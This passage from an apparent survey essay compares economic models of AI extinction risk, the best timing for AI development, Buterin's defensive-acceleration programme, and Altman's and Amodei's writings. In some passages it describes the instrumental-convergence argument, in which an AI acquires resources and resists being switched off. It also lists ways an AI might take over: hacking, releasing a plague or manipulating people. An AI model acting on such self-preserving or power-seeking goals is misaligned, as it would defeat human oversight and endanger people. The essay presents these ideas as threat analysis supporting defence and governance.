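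Despite the 55-fold gain, the gamble raises expected utility by only 12%, from the 6 that people started with to 6.7 (a 67% chance of a utility of 10).

The result is also very sensitive to the hazard rate. At 2% a year, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below the value of a year of life, so people should stop at once. At 0.5% they should continue for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, a safer technology can therefore lead people to take a larger total risk, because they use it for much longer. Jones's model has the form of a joint forecast, but nobody has measured the hazard, and he calls his values for it "completely made up".

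### What extra wealth and longer life are worth

Logarithmic utility probably makes great wealth look too attractive. Economists describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a parameter $\gamma$. Logarithmic utility has a $\gamma$ of 1, and a higher $\gamma$ means that another dollar matters less to the rich. When $\gamma$ is 2, Jones's utility function becomes

$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

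This again starts at 6 but can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With a $\gamma$ of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%. With a $\gamma$ of 1.5, which many economists would consider reasonable, they should stop after about eight years, at a risk of 8%, so the one-in-three gamble is an extreme case.

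The acceptable risk also changes if AI lengthens life. In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a single risk at the moment people adopt AI, and calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. Successful AI may halve that death rate.

| What successful AI brings | $\gamma$ = 1.01 | $\gamma$ = 2 | $\gamma$ = 3 |
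|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the deaths | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the deaths | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For the two higher values of $\gamma$, AI's medical benefits account for nearly all of the acceptable risk. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% annual death rate raises the effective discount rate to 2%. Halving the death rate lowers it to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and by itself justifies a risk of up to 25%. If AI reduced deaths by a tenth instead of half, the acceptable risk by the same calculation would be only 5%.

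Optimists therefore have a much better argument from medicine than from growth. For people who are already fairly rich, faster growth justifies an extinction risk of only a few per cent. Jones notes that poorer people should accept more risk for higher consumption, since they have more to gain.

### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Jones assumes that people who give up AI face no other risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the investor and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, starts from a world that is already dangerous. They point out that a society would keep its present level of risk for ever if it stopped developing technology. If that risk were 0.1% a year, the society would have a 63% chance of destroying itself within a thousand years, and would almost certainly do so given enough time.

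They define total risk as the sum of the hazard over all future time. If $A$ is the level of technology and $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it rises, that sum is

$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

and the chance of never suffering a self-inflicted existential catastrophe is $e^{-X}$. Speed is in the denominator because a society that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each level of technology.

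Faster growth looks safer only for state risk, which comes from having a technology in the world, such as nuclear arsenals, and builds up over time. Transition risk comes from developing something new, which Bostrom compares to drawing a ball from an urn of possible inventions, and it may rise with the speed of development.

Suppose that at the present speed of progress, humanity faces 100 dangerous years, with a 0.1% risk of extinction in each, and is safe afterwards. If progress goes twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years. The total risk then depends on how the faster pace affects the yearly risk.

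| Yearly hazard when progress doubles in speed | Total risk at present speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Doubles | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Quadruples | 9.5% | 18.1% |

The first row describes pure state risk. In the second row, each invention carries a fixed risk, so making the same inventions sooner doesn't change the total risk. Jones's yearly hazard works this way. The third row could apply if researchers run many experiments at once and have no time to learn from one before starting the next.

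Speed also makes no difference if the danger never ends, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed. Everything in the table depends on the assumption that humanity is safe after the dangerous period.

The newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". But according to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, as in the third row. There can then be a safest speed, above which the extra transition risk outweighs the reduction in state risk.

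### Whether wealth buys enough safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the dangerous period to end because richer people buy more safety. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, and the future they could lose becomes more valuable. The hazard may therefore rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich enough to pay for protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop.

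In their model, technology $A$ determines how much people could consume, and they choose to keep a share $x$ of it. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous technologies. The hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. In their numerical example, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard, but halving $x$ reduces it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the hazard.

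At first people keep everything, so $x$ is 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later they give up a growing share, and the hazard falls. If $\gamma$ is above 1, it falls fast enough for the total risk to stay finite, so humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, people want extra consumption too much, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between the superpowers first became possible. They chose parameters that put the extinction risk at about 0.1% a year today, with a peak around 2049. The resulting chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. A sudden jump of ten years' progress would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. But if the technology behind the jump had its own one-time extinction risk of more than about 1.1%, the jump would make survival less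 likely.

The argument also requires protection to keep up with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that does not depend on how fast technology advances. The hazard at time $t$ is $A/(1+t)^2$. If $A$ grows like the square root of $1+t$, the total risk over all time is finite. If acceleration makes $A$ grow like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. Laws, inspections and treaties may well improve in this way.

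Evidence that wealth buys safety is mixed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy could be a shift toward safety as wealth grows. But climate change does visible damage long before it could threaten civilisation, which gives voters a reason to act, whereas an engineered pandemic might give no such warning. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year, roughly a millionth of its output, specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this figure greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out regulation and measures that also prevent smaller disasters.

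The researcher Carl Shulman criticised an early draft in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and that this fear can persist however rich they become. Military spending by wealthy nuclear powers supports his argument. Extra wealth can pay for measures against accidents that everyone wants to prevent, but two rivals who both get richer can also afford a faster arms race.

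The philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier draft of the model linked risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology (*Summary: High risk, low reward*). In the 2024 version, risk depends directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think answers him. It does answer that objection, but the fall in risk still depends on governments spending close to the right amount on safety.

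Aschenbrenner had warned of a worse possibility in the abstract of his first version. If economic growth greatly increases the danger and the returns to safety research diminish quickly, he wrote, "it may be impossible to avert an eventual existential catastrophe".

In this model, faster growth is useful partly because it brings strict regulation sooner, so the model doesn't make a case against regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that some reactions to calls for AI regulation, such as Andreessen's manifesto, might imply that society should never give up much consumption for safety, but that their paper gives no reason to think so.

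### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Bostrom reached a much more permissive conclusion than Jones by making life extension the main benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the risk of immediate universal death is $p$, launching superintelligence lengthens the average life when

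$$(1-p) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any $p$ below 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on how people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the same comparison gives a threshold of about 44%, assuming that life gets longer but not better. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33% even without discounting.

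These figures compare launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, while about one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. Without discounting, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to just under 20%. If the risk instead halved every year, the best delay would be about four years, because waiting longer would reduce the risk only slightly. If it fell by only 1% a year, launching at once would be best, since waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

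In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

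That plan only works if someone can stop at the most valuable moment. A developer that has just built the most capable system will be under great pressure to use it, especially if a competitor is a few months behind. The system also has to remain under control during the tests. A pause before release comes too late if the main danger comes from building the system.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires Bostrom's earlier work, considers the paper an argument for accelerating AI. He writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he is 65. Someone with that fear could accept Bostrom's arithmetic but disagree with him about how much safer a delay would make the launch.

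### Models that allow for a pause

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and in the corrected version a pause was sometimes the best choice.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, looks more closely at the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. He imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe from a leading AI developer below about 1%, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, because a rival could then catch up. Gan takes his main assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the developer would need 18 months to go from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms the best experts at almost all mental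 work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

By the end of that period, the hazard without protection would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If the developer put all its computing into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The developer has at most 30 months, so both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Even that may not be enough, because the developer also needs computing to build the next model.

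Gan proposes doing safety research first and following the original development path later. In his scenario, the developer's computing power quadruples every year. A developer that starts a year late can therefore repeat the path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this policy meets both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

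These results cover one scenario, and Gan says its numbers come from the forecasters' judgements. He also leaves out the rival's behaviour. If the rival used the extra year to build something equally dangerous, the world would be less safe than the 8% suggests.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that going slowly lets people learn how harmful a technology is before it is widely used. Its model can also include harms that become harder to repair as use grows. With or without such harms, the best policy is a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives. A fixed pause would be too long if the technology proved safe and possibly too short if it did not.

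### Whose lives count, and who decides

The models give different results partly because they include different people. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each individual's risk is the same. Many people would consider extinction far worse because it also prevents all future generations from existing.

In Jones's model, the effect of counting future people depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. When $\gamma$ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Birth rates stay the same in this calculation, so the population grows faster forever and the future becomes about 11 times as valuable. In a simpler example with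 a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

All these thresholds compare using AI now with never using it. Future generations would lose very little if safer AI arrived twenty years later, whereas many people alive today would die in those twenty years. Concern for future people is therefore a strong argument for delay wherever delay reduces the risk. Bostrom made this argument in 2003. In a forum note introducing his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk but left it for future work that "might never get done".

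People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Averaging over the world's population hides this conflict, and no global vote will settle it. A few companies and governments will probably choose the launch date, but everyone will share the risk.

Those few may also gain more from success than other people do. Binder (2021), in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the total risk, because they could persuade a reckless developer to launch sooner. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*,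 conclude that the danger depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as technical questions. Competition adds to the danger because if a developer expects a rival to launch anyway, waiting gives up profits and may do little to reduce the risk.

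## Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technology first

A month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, published a reply (Buterin, *My techno-optimism*, 2023). He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but asks which technologies should come first. He argues that some make the world safer much more reliably than others, and that people seeking profit will not automatically choose them. He calls his programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote two days later that the essay combines ideas "often thought to be in tension" (Nielsen, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, 2023).

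### A record of progress and an exception to it

Buterin's main evidence for optimism is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. Both world wars and the Spanish flu appear as dips, but the rise from better food, sanitation and medicine is far larger. He concludes that delaying technology in general by even a decade would be extremely harmful. He also thinks American drug regulators are too slow to approve new treatments.

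Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about what caused the progress. New technology often fixes problems that older technology created, but in his account only when people set out to fix them. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after concern about the climate had attracted engineers and public money for decades.

Smog and ozone loss are an imperfect guide to AI because they left people time to respond. Buterin writes that, unlike an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors.

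Buterin thinks AI might kill everyone because of an argument known as instrumental convergence. Whatever final goal an AI has, it will usually do better if it acquires resources and protects itself, and people occupy resources and might switch it off. This answers Andreessen's point that evolution gave software no drive to survive, since a system could seek survival as a means to something else. The argument doesn't show that developers will build systems that plan in this way. Buterin calls it speculative but notes that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He also cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5% to 10% on average.

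Buterin has two other fears about AI that don't involve extinction. People might live comfortably under friendly superintelligent machines but have no more say than pets. AI could also make tyranny easier, because dictators have always needed many people to do their surveillance and fighting, and AI could remove that need. OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that a political elite of 500 could use similar tools to control a country.

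That second fear leads him to reject most plans to put AI in the hands of one trusted body. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather have advanced AI monopolised by a single company, government or international body, or delayed by ten years for everyone. In every poll, most respondents chose the delay. They followed Buterin or his circle online, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

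### What d/acc would build

Buterin divides defence into four areas.

| Area | Main dangers | What he would develop |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains, eventually settlements on other planets |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, wastewater monitoring, rapid tests, open-source vaccines |
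| Cyber | Hacking, theft and spam | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptographic proofs |
| Information | Fraud and falsehood | Community Notes, prediction markets, warnings about scams |

The cryptographic proofs would let someone show, for example, that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are. Community Notes is a feature of the social network X that displays a correction when users who normally disagree about politics rate it as helpful. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet gives an estimate of the event's probability.

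The biological plans are the most detailed. Buterin wants the world to go from the first cases of a new disease to a locally made nasal-spray vaccine within a month. Cleaner indoor air would slow the spread in the meantime. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades after two months because most buildings filter their air and 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket device detects the virus.

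A short calculation shows why several partial defences could be enough. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air prevents 40% of those infections, and masks and staying at home prevent 45% of the rest, the number falls to

$$3 \times 0.6 \times 0.55 = 0.99$$

An outbreak shrinks when this number is below one, which neither measure would achieve alone. Filters also work against pathogens nobody has identified yet.

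Buterin also has a political reason for preferring defence. Switzerland could give most power to its cantons partly because mountains made it hard to invade, whereas people on open plains needed a strong ruler to protect them. Technology could offer similar protection. Governments have less reason to impose lockdowns if vaccines arrive quickly, and less reason to spy on everyone to catch hackers if computers are secure.

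### The older idea behind it

Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of differential technological development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Differential technological development, which Bostrom (2002) recommended in *Existential Risks*, means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed this idea into a policy for governments, companies and charities that fund research. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as when a laboratory weakens a virus before studying it. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, limits the harm without changing the dangerous technology. A substitute provides similar benefits at less risk, such as solar power instead of coal.

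The policy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", and their main precedent is clean energy. The peer-reviewed version, retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), reaches the same conclusion. But clean energy is a favourable case, because scientists understood the danger of carbon dioxide decades before the worst damage and engineers already knew how to make solar cells.

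Bostrom would slow or stop some technologies and promote others, as would Sandbrink and colleagues. Buterin's 2023 essay mostly proposes promoting defensive technologies. This emphasis matters because defenders benefit from their own progress only to the extent that it keeps up with attackers' progress.

### Defence as a race between growth rates

The idea of an offence–defence balance comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it, for the conquest of territory, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1.

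Suppose, as an invented example, that the capability of attackers doubles every five months and that of defenders every eight. If the two start level, the ratio between them after $t$ months is

$$\frac{\text{attack}}{\text{defence}} = 2^{\,t/5\,-\,t/8}$$

After two years, attack has grown 28-fold and defence eightfold, so the ratio of attack to defence is about 3.5 and doubles roughly every 13 months. The defenders would have lost ground throughout, even though an eightfold improvement would look impressive in their progress report.

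An offset claim is therefore a claim about how fast defence improves relative to attack, and a list of promising defences cannot establish it. Kurzweil inferred from computer viruses that defences would keep up. Buterin treats this as something people must bring about, by shortening the doubling time for defence or lengthening the doubling time for attack. A head start also helps, but only for a while, and defenders in the example who began with a 3.5-fold lead would lose it in two years.

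Buterin doubts that competition among many superintelligent AIs would keep them in balance, as some opponents of a single global project hope, because a small lead could grow. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead.

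### Why more spending on both sides can favour defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the ratio of investments isn't enough to predict who wins. The total amount matters too. Their clearest model concerns software flaws. A program has $N$ flaws, and an attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. Let $A$ and $D$ be the numbers of flaws that the attacker's and the defender's efforts would be expected to uncover. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

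$$S = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker has on average 1.6 usable flaws when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and none when each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender still leaves many gaps, but helps the defender once few gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for armies along a border, where small forces leave stretches unguarded and large ones can cover the whole line.

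The table below applies this model to the growth rates from the earlier example. In each row, the two sides search a new program with 100 flaws, and each side starts with enough effort to find one flaw.

| Months | Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Ratio | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 24 | 28 | 8 | 3.5 | 26 |
| 36 | 147 | 23 | 6.5 | 77 |
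| 48 | 776 | 64 | 12 | 36 |
| 54 | 1,783 | 108 | 17 | 0 |

The defender ends up completely safe even though the attacker makes 17 times as much effort, but the attacker first has an enormous advantage for more than a year. An optimist about the long run and a pessimist about the next three years could therefore both be right. For a catastrophe that people cannot recover from, the outcome would depend on those three years.

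The good outcome depends on the defender being able to close every gap. But companies keep writing new code with new flaws, and many of their customers install fixes late or never. On the other hand, Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that defenders do better if both sides find the same flaws, which seems likely when both use similar automated tools.

Missile defence probably lacks this turning point. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, which launches two interceptors at each, and an interceptor succeeds half the time. On average, 2.5 missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 25 get through, because interceptors miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe unfortunately leave attacks with pathogens for later work, although these are among the most likely sources of catastrophe. Filtering the air in buildings might work like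 fully guarding a border, because the number of buildings is finite. Vaccines designed for one pathogen at a time seem closer to interceptors.

Even a real shift towards defence could at first make things worse in a world that favours attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when the balance is in the middle, because there they need large arsenals to deter each other and any wars are big. The result is about states that can deter each other, so it is less relevant to a terrorist who expects to die.

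### Telling defence from attack

d/acc requires funders to know which technologies are defensive, and Buterin admits that some fall on both sides. He compares defence to freedom, a concept that remains useful even though people argue about its edges. Nuclear weapons favour attackers, he writes, while nuclear power is neutral.

Some of the most important cases fall on the border between defensive and offensive technology. A program that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them, depending on who runs it first. A biologist may need to study how a virus could become more contagious in order to design a vaccine, and publishing the results could help someone make that virus. Missile defences protect cities, but a country with good enough ones could strike first without fearing retaliation, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union limited them by treaty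 in 1972.

Many items on Buterin's list are passive, so Joy's objection to active shields does not apply to them. Classifying a technology as defensive is most reliable for simple equipment that blocks many attacks at once, and least reliable for knowledge. Funders could start with such equipment and leave the harder cases for review.

Labeling each technology as defensive or offensive also misses how technologies affect one another. Faster computers help people design both pathogens and vaccines. Whether to speed up progress in computers depends on which of the two they help more, and that can change from year to year.

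### Who pays for defence

A company that cleans the air in its offices benefits from fewer sick days. Other people also benefit when an outbreak fades, but the company cannot charge them, so it will spend less than would be best for society. The problem is worse for open-source vaccines because anyone may copy them. Buterin insists on openness partly so that people can check what they are asked to trust, and he acknowledges that openness makes it harder to run a business.

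Much of the early money came from coins that the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent Buterin in 2021 without being asked. The proceeds funded CryptoRelief, which works on medical research in India, and Balvi, which supports open-source projects against airborne diseases. By early 2025 Buterin could point to progress on vaccines and medical imaging, and governments had begun to use cryptographic proofs for identity documents. He also conceded that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

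Buterin has worked on quadratic funding as a steadier source of funding, in which a sponsor adds to small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so one with a hundred $1 donations receives $10,000, while one with a single $100 donation receives $100. The formula rewards broad support, but critics found that it came to reward popularity, so that visible applications did well and obscure but essential software got nothing.

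In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors consider narrower questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a given project. AI models compete to answer thousands of these questions, and the jurors check a small random sample. This might reward neglected software fairly, but it does not raise any money, and a small fund will not pay for filters in every school and hospital, however fairly it is divided.

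Libertarians distrust the concept of public goods because governments have used it to justify central planning. Buterin shares some of their distrust and answers that funding can be decentralised. Investors can also fund products that can make money. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First runs a programme called "def/acc", which 80,000 Hours advertised alongside its interview with Buterin. He discussed d/acc with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado at Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), part of a one-day summit at an Ethereum conference. In 2026 he proposed tools that would protect privacy but do little about pandemics. They would let people run language models on their own hardware, or pay for a remote model without revealing that successive requests come from the same person.

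### Short timelines and the case for slowing down

People who worry about AI safety told Buterin that his plan would take too long. They might have been happy to spend half a century building defences, but they expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that on this schedule, accelerating good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous ones. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received, and replied with two policies for a world in which superintelligence might be only five years away.

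Buterin first proposes legal liability for harm caused by AI. He would hold users responsible because they decide what to do with a system. This would encourage developers to build tools that follow their users' intentions. Since some users are poor or anonymous, he would extend liability to the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. His most original suggestion is to make the owners of equipment pay if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a strong reason to improve their security.

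Liability adapts to new technology better than a rule with a fixed threshold. California's proposed AI safety law SB-1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a very good model for about $6 million. But the threat of a lawsuit does the least to deter the worst disasters. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the first $50 billion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Buterin also notes that militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, are largely above the law.

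If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, could contain a module that stops them unless it receives signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would cover all devices or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

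The numbers are plausible for a delay of that length. If a leading developer's computing power quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, a 90% cut would return it to its level 20 months earlier, and a 99% cut to its level 40 months earlier. The developer would keep any better algorithms it had found since then. The cut would also affect researchers using AI to design defences, unless they could manage with the remaining computers.

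Buterin says a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Covid vaccine developers did in about eleven months what normally takes around ten years, which suggests a smaller but still large speedup.

An accelerationist could object that this lets any one of three organisations switch off the world's AI industry by refusing to sign, which is odd for a philosophy that distrusts central control. Buterin can answer that the organisations could only stop machines, not direct them, and that the mechanism would apply to all countries alike. He contrasts it with Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. He thinks that proposal combines the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power.

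He regards both policies as temporary because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. After that, people would have to rely on the defences they had built. He lists three ways an AI might take over and matches each with a field of d/acc: cyber defence if it hacks computers, biological defence if it releases a plague, and information defence if it manipulates people.

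The list covers only the methods people have thought of, and a much more intelligent opponent might find another. Buterin had conceded in 2023 that his four kinds of defence did not solve the problem of superintelligence. His longer-term answer is for people to merge with AI, first through tools that keep a human involved at each step, then through brain–computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually by copying their minds onto computers.

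One of Buterin's arguments counts against the early stages of this plan. He thinks humans could not keep giving orders to superintelligent machines, because civilisations that left the decisions to machines would outperform those that did not. A machine that has to wait for a human brain would be at the same disadvantage, even with a fast connection. Uploaded minds might avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to upload a mind, and critics who expect superintelligence within a few years would not expect brain science to solve that first.

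## Altman's and Amodei's essays, 2015 to 2026

Buterin wanted governments to be able to slow AI down at a critical moment. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to slow down, and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, agreed within days. Both men had forecast rapid progress for years and had built companies based on that forecast. Altman first wrote about the danger and later mainly about the benefits. Amodei wrote a long essay about the benefits and another about the risks before he gave dates for both together.

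### Altman's warning of 2015

Altman wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, months before he co-founded OpenAI. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but less likely to kill everyone.

Altman argued that a machine could wipe out humanity in passing, out of indifference rather than malice, much as people remove bacteria when they wash their hands. This is the instrumental-convergence argument, which Buterin later cited. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, Altman had learned that programs often achieve their objectives in ways nobody predicted.

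Altman inferred this danger from a trend in progress that he, like Kurzweil, described as double exponential, because programs and computers were both improving exponentially and software would eventually improve itself. Progress might look slow for years and then "go vertical". But he gave no probability, and he found it hard to say whether superhuman machines were ten years away or a hundred. The essay also left out the benefits that the same trend could bring.

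That June he told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies", as Galef (2015) reports in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*. He also said that in President Obama's place he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research. In May 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made him famous, he joined other technologists in publicly warning that AI posed a "risk of extinction", according to Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a ‘risk of extinction’*.

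### Three essays about abundance

Altman's later essays are more precise, but mostly about benefits. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicted that programs able to think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and eventually do almost everything. He expected the cost of labour to fall towards zero. He asked readers to imagine housing, food and education halving in price every two years for decades, a rate that would cut the price of a $300,000 house to about $300 in twenty years.

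The danger in this essay is economic. Altman warned that most people would end up worse off if policy didn't adapt. He proposed that large companies and landowners pay a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of their shares and land into a fund for all American adults. He estimated that after a decade each adult would receive about $13,500 a year.

In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman thought superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from publication is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. He admitted that the story would not be entirely positive and expected upheaval in the labour market. He also warned that people might fight wars over AI if they built too little computing infrastructure, which is an argument for going faster.

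*The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) gives the most dates. Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025. He wrote that systems that could produce novel insights would probably follow in 2026, and robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. OpenAI claims to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. If the solution holds up, it comfortably meets the prediction for 2026.

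Altman expected several processes to reinforce one another. AI helps scientists build better AI, the money it earns pays for more data centres, and robots will one day build more robots. He called the first of these a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In 2015, he had feared that self-improving software could cause a sudden loss of control. Ten years later, he saw it as a source of wonders and expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit". TechRadar also quotes him describing a "long arc of exponential technological progress".

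The mathematics supports his account of how such growth might feel, because an exponential curve has no special point at which it turns upwards. If AI becomes twice as capable every year, each year people see systems twice as good as those they were used to. But a laboratory that can control this year's system may be unable to control one eight times as capable, and it will have only three years to learn how.

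Altman discusses safety in about 225 words. He proposes that developers first solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He spends one sentence on solving alignment, more than half of it a parenthesis about social media feeds. He doesn't estimate the chance that alignment fails, though he does estimate that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity.

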